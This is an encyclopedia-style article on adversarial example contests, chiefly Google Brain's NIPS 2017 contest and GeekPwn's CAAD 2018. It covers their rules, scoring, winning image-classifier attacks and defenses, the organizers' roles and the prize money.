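# Jointly organized Chinese–Western adversarial example contests

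## Adversarial example contests and the 2017 model they followed

In an adversarial example contest, some entrants submit programs that alter images or other inputs so that an AI model labels them wrongly. Others submit models meant to label the altered inputs correctly. The organizers run every attacking program against every model and count the mistakes. A contest is jointly organized if at least one Chinese and one Western institution are named among its organizers, advisers or judges.

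The main case is the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), which the Shanghai-based hacking contest GeekPwn ran in 2018 with researchers from UC Berkeley and Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning research group. CAAD had an online contest and live rounds in Las Vegas and Shanghai. The later cases are the Chinese company Alibaba's contests at two academic conferences, IJCAI in 2019 and CVPR in 2021, and contests attached to CVPR workshops since 2022. CAAD took most of its rules from a 2017 contest that Google Brain organized without a Chinese partner, so the account starts there.

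### One altered image

Akiba's *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition* explains adversarial examples with a photograph of a panda. An image classifier, a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, correctly labels it "panda". Someone then creates an adversarial example by adding a faint layer of calculated noise to the photograph. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it "gibbon" with very high confidence.

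Each pixel in a digital image has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Contest rules limit how much an attack may change any of these values. This perturbation limit is written ε and is also known as an L-infinity bound. With ε = 16, an attack may change a red value of 120 to anything from 104 to 136.

The limit also makes automatic scoring possible. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that having people label every altered image would be slow and expensive, whereas an image that stays close enough to the panda photograph can keep the panda's label. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" and helped organize the 2017 contest, called this a toy game. He valued it for basic research because the rules are clear and defenders find it extremely hard to win, but he did not regard it as a model of real security problems, in which attackers are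 not limited to small changes.

Attacks differ in their goal and in what the attacker knows. A non-targeted attack on the panda succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand, such as "gibbon", which is considerably harder. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights. Some black-box attackers can still send the model test images and see its outputs, but the 2017 contest did not allow this.

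The simplest attack takes a single step. Researchers call it the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y_{true})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, treated as a list of colour values, and $x^{adv}$ is the altered one. $y_{true}$ is the correct label, "panda". $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. The attack therefore moves nearly every colour value by $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

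Computing that gradient requires the model's weights, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The attacker can instead alter the panda to fool their own classifier and submit the result to the unknown one. This relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) put the share of examples that transfer at between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

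The most popular defense in research papers of the time was adversarial training, which adds altered images of pandas, still labelled "panda", to the model's training data. Models trained this way tended to resist the attack used in training but not others. The training also often caused gradient masking, in which the gradient becomes useless to an attacker but the boundary between "panda" and "gibbon" stays roughly where it was, so examples made on a different model still fool the trained one. A variant called ensemble adversarial training, which uses altered images made on several models, largely fixed the masking.

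### The NIPS 2017 contest

Researchers had trouble telling whether any of these methods worked. Someone who proposes a defense usually also picks the attacks to test it on, and a good result may only mean that nobody has tried the right attack. Google Brain responded with a contest in which independent teams built the attacks and the defenses, so each side had a reason to beat the other. The contest was part of the first competition track at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017) lists three organizers, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, all with Google addresses, and offers no prize money. The best entrants were invited to present their work at the conference.

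The contest ran from July to 1 October 2017, with three optional development rounds before the final. It had three tracks: non-targeted attack, targeted attack, and defense. Entrants uploaded programs through Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and the organizers ran them on 100 virtual machines. The final round drew 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks, and 107 defenses.

For test material, the organizers used the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs for which good classifiers already existed, but gathered images that had never appeared in a public dataset. An existing classifier generated the labels, and people checked them. Entrants received 1,000 of the images for development, and the organizers kept the other 5,000 secret until the final.

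The organizers divided the images into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation limit for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. The attack program received the limit only when it ran. If an altered image exceeded the limit, the organizers' software brought it back within the limit. Each program had 500 seconds per batch. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) report in *CAAD 2018* that the machine had 24 GB of memory and one Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processor. The time limit mattered to attackers because stronger attacks compute more gradients on more models. The winning non-targeted attack took a median of 423 seconds.

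### Scoring

A non-targeted attack $a$ earned one point each time a defense mislabelled one of its images. Let $m(a, d)$ be the number of images, out of $N$, that defense $d$ mislabels after attack $a$ has altered them. The attack's score was the share of possible points it won:

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{d \in D} m(a, d)}{N\,|D|}$$

$D$ is the set of defenses and $|D|$ their number. A targeted attack $b$ also receives a chosen wrong label for each image, and only that label counted. Its score therefore uses $h(b, d)$, the number of images to which defense $d$ gives the chosen label:

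$$S(b) = \frac{\sum_{d \in D} h(b, d)}{N\,|D|}$$

A defense $d$ earned a point for every correct label, over the set $A$ of all attacks, targeted and non-targeted together:

$$S(d) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \left(N - m(a, d)\right)}{N\,|A|}$$

Suppose two non-targeted attacks meet two defenses on 100 images. The cells in the middle give the number of images that each defense mislabels.

| | Defense P | Defense Q | Attack's score |
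|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60 | 20 | 80/200 = 0.40 |
| Attack B | 30 | 40 | 70/200 = 0.35 |
| Defense's score | 110/200 = 0.55 | 140/200 = 0.70 | |

Attack A wins because it has the higher average, although it fools defense Q on only 20 images. Attack B fools every defense on at least 30 images, so an attacker who had to get past one defense without knowing which might well prefer B.

When scoring each side, the organizers ignored opposing programs that crashed or ran out of time. Dividing the published point totals by the scores shows that 145 attacks and 105 defenses entered the final calculation. The averages also somewhat overstated the defenses' strength, because 65 of the 156 submitted attacks were targeted, a type the organizers considered much weaker.

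After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues calculated a worst-case score for each entry. This was a defense's accuracy against the attack that worked best against it, or a non-targeted attack's success against the defense it was least effective against. These scores did not affect the ranking, and they make the results look much worse.

| Entry | Rank | Score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
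| TSAIL, defense | 1 | 0.953 | 0.118 |
| iyswim, defense | 2 | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| Rafael Moraes, defense | 24 | 0.872 | 0.536 |
| Organizers' best baseline defense | 56 | 0.773 | 0.019 |
| TSAIL, non-targeted attack | 1 | 0.782 | 0.136 |
| Sangxia, non-targeted attack | 2 | 0.777 | 0.341 |
| Organizers' one-step attack | 44 | 0.346 | 0.017 |

A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, competing as TSAIL, won all three tracks. At least one submitted attack cut the team's defense to about 12% accuracy, and the defense with the highest worst-case accuracy finished 24th. The rules favored defenses that did well against the typical attack of 2017. Most of those attacks were similar, following the gradients of a few public classifiers step by step.

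Akiba's team at Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, trained a neural network in advance to turn any photograph into an adversarial one, so the attack needed only a single pass through that network during the contest. It took 76 seconds per batch and came fourth. The attack flattened fine textures such as the panda's fur and added shapes like jigsaw pieces, which led many classifiers to label the images "jigsaw puzzle". Akiba reports that the attack ranked first in another participant's analysis, which gave more weight to success against strong defenses.

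### The winning attack

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off between one-step and repeated attacks. The one-step attack relies on the loss rising in a straight line as the image changes. This stops being true for larger changes, so the attack often fails even against the model it was computed on. Repeating the step many times in small increments fixes that, but the repeated attack exploits quirks of the one model and transfers badly to others.

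Their remedy comes from the way engineers train neural networks. The attack keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the total, where the ordinary repeated attack follows only the latest gradient:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{true})}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y_{true}) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x_t$, and $g_t$ is the running total, which starts at zero. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to the ordinary repeated attack; the team used $\mu = 1$, which adds up all the gradients. The division rescales each gradient so that the absolute values of its entries sum to one, because raw gradients vary widely in size between steps. The step size $\alpha$ is $\varepsilon/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, which keeps the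 image within the limit.

Dong and colleagues tested the method at ε = 16 on 1,000 images. They built adversarial examples on a classifier called Inception v3 and tried them on another, Inception v4. The one-step attack fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images, the ordinary repeated attack on 22.8% and the momentum attack on 48.8%. On Inception v3, whose weights the attacker had, the rates were 72.3%, 100% and 100%. Momentum thus more than doubled the repeated attack's success rate on Inception v4 without reducing it on Inception v3. On its own, momentum did little against models with ensemble adversarial training. Only 7.8% of the examples made on Inception v3 fooled the strongest of these models.

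Attacking several models at once helped more. The team averaged the models' logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities, and ran the momentum attack on the average. A change that raises the loss of many models is more likely to work on one the attacker has never seen. When the team held out an adversarially trained model and built the attack on six others, the success rate against the held-out model was between 23% and 40%. The contest entry combined eight models and took ten steps.

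In the targeted track the team saw no transfer, so it attacked the public models that defenders were most likely to have built on. This was effectively a white-box attack wherever the team guessed correctly, and it won with a score of 0.402. Defenders did rely heavily on such models. The second-placed defense put random resizing and padding in front of a public adversarially trained classifier, and the fourth-placed one smoothed each image before passing it to several public models. The nominally black-box contest was therefore partly white-box, because attackers had access to the classifiers many defenders used, though not to the preprocessing they added.

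### The winning defense and its failure

The Tsinghua defense also processed images before they reached the classifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a second neural network, a denoiser, to clean images such as the panda photograph. They first trained it to make the cleaned pixels match the original pixels. This removed much of the noise, but accuracy on images attacked at ε = 4 rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%, because each layer of the classifier amplified the remaining noise. Near the output, the disturbance was almost as large as with no cleaning.

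So they changed what the denoiser had to match. The new loss compares the classifier's internal response to the two images:

$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

$\hat{x}$ is the cleaned image, $x$ the original, and $f_l$ the output of the classifier's layer $l$, chosen near the top. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. This trains the denoiser to make the classifier respond as it would to the clean panda, so the denoiser may leave the pixels noisy. Liao and colleagues found that its images differed more from the originals than the attacked ones did. Accuracy on the same attacked images rose to 75.2%, compared with 76.7% for the undefended classifier on clean images. For the contest, the team trained denoisers for four classifiers and averaged the four outputs. The entry was fast, taking about 50 seconds per batch.

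Liao and colleagues claimed robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks, but acknowledged in a footnote that their white-box tests were "oblivious", meaning that the attacker knew the classifier's weights but didn't know a denoiser was used. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested the defense against an attacker who knew about the denoiser and had its weights. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network without random parts, so such an attacker can compute the gradient through the denoiser and classifier together. They used a standard repeated gradient attack, unmodified. At ε = 4, the smallest limit in the contest, accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded every time.

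The contest result still holds in a narrow sense, since the denoiser did beat the attacks that other teams wrote in 2017 without seeing it, which is all that the rules tested. It is doubtful how well the denoiser would hold up against a better-informed black-box attacker. Athalye and Carlini note that even a black-box attacker may know that a defense is in place, and that in their experience defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), a proposal for another contest, set out to test models continuously, including against attacks created after the models were submitted.

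These results describe image classifiers of 2017. As of 2025, researchers were still pursuing several approaches to defense. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists input transformations, variants of adversarial training and deliberately imprecise hardware among the popular ones. The survey also repeats the claim that the guided denoiser makes a model more robust to white-box attack, seven years after Athalye and Carlini refuted it, so a defense's inclusion in the survey is weak evidence that it works.

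The Tsinghua team presented both of its methods at the conference session in December 2017. *Competition I* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017), the programme entry for the session, lists Dawn Song, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, as the invited speaker who introduced the subject. According to Sharma and colleagues, the contest rules required entrants to publish their code, and the winners put their attacks and their denoiser online. Entrants to CAAD the next year could download the winning programs and improve on them. CAAD's rules differed mainly in allowing larger perturbations and less computing time.

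## How GeekPwn set up CAAD with researchers from Google Brain and Berkeley

The Shanghai security company KEEN had been running GeekPwn for four years when it announced CAAD in April 2018. TechNode (2018), in an interview that GeekPwn paid for, reports that Wang Qi, who goes by Daniel Wang in English, founded the KEEN team in 2011 after working as a security analyst at Microsoft. InfoconDB's *Yuhao Song*, an entry in a database of conference speakers, lists Song, a researcher on the GeekPwn program, as a co-founder. The Hacker News' *The Keen Team* (2014) also lists Lv Yiping, then the parent company's chief operating officer, as a co-founder.

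KEEN became known through Pwn2Own, a contest that pays hackers for breaking into widely used software and phones. According to Shine's *Local geeks win big at hacking competition*, KEEN's team broke into an iPhone within 30 seconds at the 2013 mobile edition in Tokyo, the first Pwn2Own contest a Chinese team had entered. The team later became part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, whose Keen Security Lab traces its origin to Keen Team and gives January 2016 as its founding date. KEEN continued GeekPwn and had its own research group, GeekPwn Lab.

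GeekPwn began in 2014. "Pwn" is hacker slang for taking control of a device, and entrants won money by doing this to phones, game software and household gadgets. KEEN reported the flaws to the manufacturers. People from American institutions and teams took part well before CAAD. Shine's *The ‘good guys’ are trying to beat the baddies to the punch* quotes Jin Yier, an assistant professor at the University of Central Florida who had returned to China for a GeekPwn contest in Beijing. In 2016 GeekPwn ran in Shanghai and Silicon Valley at the same time. Nick Stephens of the hacking team Shellphish won that year's top prize of 350,000 yuan for breaking into the protected area of a Huawei phone.

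Chinese teams won 79% of the prize money at Pwn2Own in 2017. Dark Reading reports that in 2018, CAAD's first year, China banned participation in Western contests because it considered knowledge of software flaws too important to national security. It is unclear whether the ban affected CAAD, since a Chinese company ran the contest and it dealt with altered images. KEEN's announcements do not mention the ban.

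### The 2016 demonstration

Ian Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin appeared at GeekPwn two years before CAAD. The organizer, KEEN (2016), reported that they presented their latest research on physical adversarial examples at the Silicon Valley session. Goodfellow's own list of talks, which Tencent Cloud reposted, also includes the event, as a "presentation and live demo" with Kurakin.

Most research on adversarial examples assumed that the attacker could give the classifier a digital file directly. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition door can't do that, because the image reaches the classifier through a camera, which might blur away the small changes the attack relies on. In 2016, Kurakin and his co-authors photographed adversarial images with a phone and gave the photos to an ImageNet classifier, which still mislabelled a large fraction of them. This result suggested a new kind of target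 to the company behind GeekPwn, a contest about breaking into phones and smart devices.

Goodfellow was then at OpenAI. TechNode's June 2018 CAAD article, which GeekPwn also paid for, introduces him as a senior researcher at Google Brain when describing the 2016 demonstration, but that was his job in 2018. The slides for *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), a guest lecture at Berkeley on 5 October 2016, list him as "OpenAI Research Scientist", and KEEN's release that November also calls him an OpenAI scientist. He had moved to Google Brain by 14 September 2017, the date on the slides for *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017). The two men therefore worked for different organizations when GeekPwn first dealt with them.

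The June article also says that Goodfellow showed the altered panda picture, and it doesn't mention a camera. He may well have shown the picture too, but KEEN's 2016 report and his own list describe the demonstration as one of physical adversarial examples.

GeekPwn's accounts of how it became interested in AI vary. GeekPwn (2017) wrote that the 2016 demonstration had "triggered" its attention, but the same release dates its research on attacking machine learning to the end of 2015. A KEEN release of August 2018 puts the start at GeekPwn's founding in 2014. Wang told TechNode that he started from a "generational confrontation network". This is probably a literal translation of the Chinese term for a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces fake data and the other tries to detect it. Goodfellow invented this technique, which is different from adversarial examples.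 Wang said he then asked whether he could make a "dirty sample" that would confuse an AI system.

GeekPwn held its first session on AI security in 2017. Entrants could attack AI systems, for instance by unlocking a phone with the wrong face, or use AI to attack something else. At the Shanghai event that year, five groups used synthetic speech to fool systems that identify people by voice. These were demonstrations against a chosen product. GeekPwn did not yet have a contest between attacks and defenses like the one Google Brain ran at NIPS that year.

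### Who launched CAAD

When KEEN announced CAAD, the NIPS contest had already connected Kurakin, Goodfellow, Dawn Song and Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University. Zhu, who would join the CAAD panel, co-authored the report on the NIPS contest with Kurakin and colleagues.

The earliest announcement is a Chinese article on the news site Huanqiu, timestamped 16 April 2018. *全球顶尖黑客大赛GeekPwn2018喊你去拉斯维加斯*, whose title invites readers to the hacking contest in Las Vegas, says that GeekPwn took the lead (率先牵头) in jointly launching (共同发起) CAAD with Google Brain, Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science, and other AI institutions. Goodfellow, Kurakin and Song would be among the judges.

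In its English release two days later, KEEN (2018) states that GeekPwn "will organize CAAD" and that it is honored to have the three researchers on the judging committee, but does not mention the joint launch. The Chinese notice presents Google Brain and a Berkeley department as partners, whereas the English release names only the three researchers and their employers. The difference matters because a professor can agree to judge a contest without her university taking part. Neither text mentions an agreement with Google or Berkeley.

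TechNode's June article gives the researchers a larger role, stating that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Song "co-directed" the contest. It also names four members of the advisory team and judging panel: Kurakin, Song, Zhu Jun and Wang Haibing, the director of GeekPwn Lab. These four are given as examples, so Goodfellow may also have been a member, though it is odd to omit the best-known name. Two of the four were from Western institutions and two from Chinese ones. Zhu was also the instructor of TSAIL, the Tsinghua team that had won at NIPS and also entered CAAD.

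Neither KEEN's August release about the Las Vegas event nor TechNode's interview with Wang that month mentions Kurakin, Goodfellow or Song. The results announcement of 27 November mentions them again, stating that the three "jointly launched" the match and named it (GeekPwn, 2018). That sentence does not mention GeekPwn, but near the top, the same release describes CAAD as a new competition "launched by GeekPwn2018".

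GeekPwn probably never settled on a description of the Western researchers' role, so its publicity writers called them judges, directors or founders to suit the occasion. These titles don't reflect a steady promotion, since the Chinese notice already described a joint launch in April.

All of these accounts come from GeekPwn's side. KEEN and GeekPwn issued the English releases, and GeekPwn paid for both TechNode articles. Huanqiu's notice carries the site's copyright line, but it is promotional and ends by inviting readers to register on GeekPwn's website. GeekPwn had an obvious reason to emphasize its connection with Google Brain, which had run the contest that CAAD followed.

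No account written by Kurakin, Goodfellow or Song of how CAAD was founded is readily available. The closest text from the Western side is *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, an August 2018 proposal co-written by Kurakin for a different contest. It confirms his experience with such contests but doesn't establish that he helped direct CAAD.

Sharma and colleagues, who entered CAAD but had no part in running it, describe its rules as nearly identical to those of NIPS 2017. This is some indirect evidence that Kurakin and Goodfellow supplied the rules, but GeekPwn could also have copied them, because the NIPS rules were public and a detailed report on the contest was available by April 2018.

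The title of judge is not very informative either, because a judge has little to decide once the rules are set and scoring is automatic. The useful work would have come earlier, in choosing the perturbation and time limits, preparing the images and checking the scoring program. None of the announcements states who did this work.

The safest conclusion is that GeekPwn initiated and organized CAAD, and that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Song at least allowed it to use their names. Kurakin probably also gave advice, since he appears in every list of judges or directors and had run the same kind of contest the year before. It is unknown how much time the three researchers spent on it.

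### From a Las Vegas event to an online contest

The plan for the contest itself changed a good deal between April and the autumn.

| Text (2018) | Form of the contest | Prize money for CAAD |
|---|---|---|
| KEEN, 18 April | An event in Las Vegas in August | Maximum of $30,000 per track |
| TechNode, 23 June | Online, with registration from 10 May to 31 August; a showcase in Las Vegas and an awards ceremony in Shanghai | $100,000 in total |
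| KEEN, 13 August | A live contest in Las Vegas, held on 11 August | No figure |
| GeekPwn, 27 November | An online contest, plus a live contest in Shanghai on 24 October | $16,000 for first place in each track; $100,000 in total |

In April KEEN presented CAAD as one of several events at GeekPwn's Las Vegas session, planned for around the same time as DEF CON, the large annual hacking conference. Another was a contest in which robots had to sneak into an office, avoid laser detectors and open a safe. CAAD already had its three tracks, but KEEN did not indicate that entrants would compete from home.

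By June, most of the contest had moved online. Entrants would submit programs over the summer, as they had for NIPS, and GeekPwn would hand out the awards in Shanghai in October. Only what the article called a "showcase challenge" would still take place in Las Vegas. But the article opens by promising a real-time contest, which fits the earlier plan better than the online contest it then describes.

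GeekPwn did not explain the change, but one plausible reason is that the NIPS format doesn't suit a live audience. Entrants need months to develop their programs, and running them all takes too long to watch. Splitting CAAD in two let GeekPwn use the NIPS format online and hold a faster contest on stage.

KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018) describes the August event as the first capture-the-flag contest in machine learning, with six teams attacking one another's defenses live. GeekPwn then held another live contest in Shanghai and announced its result together with the online results. CAAD therefore had one online champion and two live champions in its first year, under different rules.

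### The prize money

GeekPwn offered $100,000 in prizes for CAAD, a large sum by the standards of the field, since the NIPS contest had offered no prize money. But this was a fairly small part of the prize pool for GeekPwn 2018, roughly an eighth of the total 5 million yuan (about $800,000). A single successful hack in the open part of the event could earn up to $150,000.

In April, KEEN wrote that each track had "a maximum prize" of $30,000, which could mean the maximum for the winner or for the whole track. KEEN used similar words and the same figure for the robot contest, and in Huanqiu's notice for that contest, the maximum of 200,000 yuan, about $32,000 at KEEN's exchange rate, is clearly what a successful team could win. If KEEN meant the same for CAAD, first prize fell by almost half, to $16,000. If it meant the total for a track, the amount rose slightly, to the $33,000 that GeekPwn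 paid per track.

According to the November release, the prizes in each track were $9,000 for second place, $6,000 for third, and $1,000 each for fourth and fifth. With the $16,000 first prize, they totaled $33,000 per track and $99,000 across the three tracks, which GeekPwn seems to have rounded up to $100,000.

GeekPwn's release is unclear about how much the overall winner, ysharma1126 (Sharma and colleagues), received. After listing the track prizes, GeekPwn writes that the team "also took home $38,000" in special awards. This seems to be the sum of the team's track prizes, since its first prizes in both attack tracks and third prize in defense add up to exactly $38,000. A separate $38,000 award would also have brought the total prize money to $137,000, well over the stated $100,000.

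## Rules, attacks and defenses in the CAAD 2018 online contest

CAAD's online contest kept the three tracks of the 2017 NIPS contest. Sharma and colleagues, whose team ysharma1126 won both attack tracks, list two rule changes: a larger perturbation limit and less computing time.

| | NIPS 2017 | CAAD 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit (ε) | 4 to 16, given to the program when it ran | 32, known in advance |
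| Time limit | 500 seconds for 100 images | 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images |
| Time per image | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Graphics processor | Nvidia Tesla K80 | Nvidia Tesla P100, a faster model |

Entrants knew the new limit while they were developing their programs, so an attack had to work at only one limit.

### Why the rules suited attacks trained in advance

Tsinghua's momentum attack, which won in 2017, does all its computation after it receives a photograph. It ran for ten steps in 2017, but Sharma and colleagues found that the CAAD time limit allowed only seven, even though published running times suggest that the newer processor ran each step about three times as fast. They entered the seven-step version in a development round and came seventh.

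An adversarial transformation network, the type of attack that earned Akiba's team fourth place in 2017, does most of this work before the contest. Its developers run many photographs through the network, check how a set of known classifiers label the altered versions, and adjust the network's weights so that the classifiers make more mistakes. This training does not count toward the time limit. During the contest, the network computes no gradients, so it can easily finish within a second.

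The larger perturbation limit probably helped too. Xiaoyi Dong, Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) entered trained networks of their own, described in *CAAD 2018: Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack Based on Adversarial Transformation Network*. They compared one of these networks with the momentum attack at limits from 1 to 32, using a classifier that neither attack had been built on. The momentum attack's success rate rose roughly linearly with the limit. The trained network's rate rose much more steeply, overtook the momentum attack's at about ε = 8 and eventually reached 99%.

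This may explain why Akiba's network did not do better in 2017. About half of the batches that year had a limit of 4 or 8, where the USTC network had no advantage. CAAD had no such batches.

### The winning non-targeted attack

Sharma and colleagues took a network trained for limits up to ε = 16 and doubled the noise it added:

$$x^{adv} = x + 2\,\left(G(x) - x\right)$$

$x$ is the panda photograph and $G(x)$ is the network's altered version. No colour value in $G(x)$ differs from the original by more than 16, so after doubling, none differs by more than 32. Doubling suits a non-targeted attack because any wrong label counts as a success, and more noise generally makes a wrong label more likely. A targeted attack requires more carefully chosen changes.

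The network was probably the one Akiba's team had published. Sharma and colleagues group it with the 2017 attacks, and its output made classifiers predict the same "jigsaw puzzle" label. The 2018 team also did not have the resources to train a similar network for the targeted track. If it was the same network, the best non-targeted attack of 2018 was the fourth-placed attack of 2017 with its noise doubled.

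The team compared it with the seven-step momentum attack on the 1,000 development images. The table gives the share of images that each defense mislabelled.

| Defense | Unaltered images | Momentum attack | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser, first in 2017 | 1.7% | 69.9% | 100% |
| Random resizing and padding, second in 2017 | 2.9% | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| NASNet, an ordinary classifier | 1.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
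| "2 MSB", the team's own | 10.7% | 60.4% | 98.0% |
| "Dropout", the team's own | 22.2% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

Both attacks had used parts of the 2017 defenses: two of the guided denoiser's four classifiers and the classifier behind the random resizing. NASNet is a cleaner test of transfer because neither attack had used it. The momentum attack already fooled NASNet on 92.9% of images, which left the trained network little room to improve, so its largest gains were against defenses that process an image before classifying it.

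Only the Dropout defense withstood the trained network on a substantial share of images. It deletes random parts of each image and fills the gaps by smoothing, which also made it mislabel more than a fifth of the unaltered images.

The USTC team trained new networks for the contest. The more successful one learned from the gap between a classifier's two most probable labels. Training reduces the correct label's lead over the next label until a wrong label becomes the most probable, then increases the wrong label's lead. When the network trains against several classifiers, the calculation for each image leaves out any classifier whose wrong label leads by 0.9 in probability, so the network works on the others.

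The team also added random noise to the altered images during training, so that the network would learn changes that survive a defense's processing. In a test at ε = 16 with a network trained against Inception v3 alone, the noise raised the fooling rates on two adversarially trained classifiers from 58% and 47% to 83% and 80%. The momentum attack's rates were 13% and 11%.

Resizing was harder to overcome. When the team enlarged the altered images, shrank them and restored their original size, the fooling rate on another unseen classifier fell from 93% to 34%, still higher than the momentum attack's 25%.

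### The winning targeted attack

In the targeted track, Sharma and colleagues had to improve the momentum attack itself because they found that it didn't transfer. Even with 1,000 steps, far more than the rules allowed, it made NASNet predict the chosen label on only 0.52% of images and the guided denoiser on none.

The team suspected that the attack was finding changes that worked only for the exact classifiers it used. Ideally, the team would have tried each change on a large random sample of classifiers, but it had too few good classifiers and too little memory, so it varied the picture instead. Before computing each gradient, the program resized the panda picture by a random amount and padded the edges. A change that works only at one exact size or position is less likely to keep working over many such steps.

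This idea came from earlier work by Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins University. Xie had helped develop the resizing step as a defense, which placed second in 2017, and he and his colleagues had since used random changes of this kind to make attacks transfer better. He was also on the team that won CAAD's defense track.

Random resizing worked well with 1,000 steps but poorly with ten, the most that CAAD's time limit allowed. The team then smoothed the gradient, replacing the value at each pixel with a weighted average of the values around it. The two changes together give

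$$\tilde{g}_t = W * \nabla_x J\left(R(x_t),\, y_{target}\right)$$

$R$ is the random resizing and padding, $y_{target}$ is the chosen wrong label, and $W$ is the Gaussian filter used for averaging. The asterisk means applying the filter across the image. The attack replaces the ordinary gradient with $\tilde{g}_t$ and changes the image in the direction that lowers the loss for the chosen label. The next table gives the share of development images that received that label.

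| Attack | NASNet | Guided denoiser | Random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, 10 steps | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random resizing, 10 steps | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With random resizing, 1,000 steps | 71.5% | 68.9% | 90.5% |
| With smoothing, 10 steps | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| With both, 10 steps | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The submitted version used both changes, with random resizing in about half of the steps, and attacked five adversarially trained classifiers. It left out Inception v3, which the team thought defenders were unlikely to use.

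Sharma and colleagues could not explain why smoothing helped so much. *CAAD-2018 Targeted Attack方向季军技术报告*, a Chinese blog post on the technical report of NorthwestSec, which came third in the track, attributes the benefit to the uneven gradients of adversarially trained models. These gradients contain many traps where a step-by-step attack gets stuck. Smoothing removes some of the traps, and a small random change after each step helps the attack escape others. NorthwestSec took the smoothing from a 2017 entrant called toshi_k and the random changes from another, Sangxia. It also tuned the step size against the publicly available defenses, including Tsinghua's.

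### A stricter test for defenses

More than 20 defenses took part in 2018. The top five scored 50.6%, 40.8%, 8.6%, 3.6% and 0.6%, according to *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the winning defense. The 2017 winner had scored 95.3%. The larger perturbations in 2018 made defense harder, but the organizers had also changed the scoring.

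The 2017 score was an average over all altered images. In 2018 there were 48 attacks, so each original photograph came back in 48 altered versions. Xie and colleagues report that the photograph counted only if the defense labelled all 48 correctly, a rule they call "all-or-nothing". If $c_i(a, d)$ is 1 when defense $d$ correctly labels attack $a$'s version of image $i$, and 0 otherwise, the score is

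$$S(d) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{a \in A} c_i(a, d)$$

$N$ is again the number of images and $A$ the set of attacks. A single mistake makes the product zero, so the defense gets no credit for the other 47 versions.

If each of 48 attacks fools a defense on 2% of images, the defense's average accuracy is 98%. If each attack's chance of success on an image also does not depend on whether the others succeed, the chance that the defense correctly labels all 48 versions of a photograph is 0.98 to the 48th power, or about 38%.

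| Success rate of each attack | Average accuracy | All-or-nothing accuracy, 48 independent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 78.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 61.7% |
| 2% | 98% | 37.9% |
| 5% | 95% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.6% |

Real attacks use similar methods and tend to succeed on the same photographs, so they are not independent. If all 48 attacks fooled a defense on the same 2% of photographs, the defense would still score 98%. The success rate of a typical attack therefore can't be worked out from a contest score. The score also depends on the number of attacks, since adding one can lower it but never raise it.

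One very effective attack is enough to ruin a defense's score, much as in the worst-case scores that Kurakin and colleagues calculated after the 2017 contest. All-or-nothing scoring is stricter than worst-case scoring because different attacks can fool the defense on different images.

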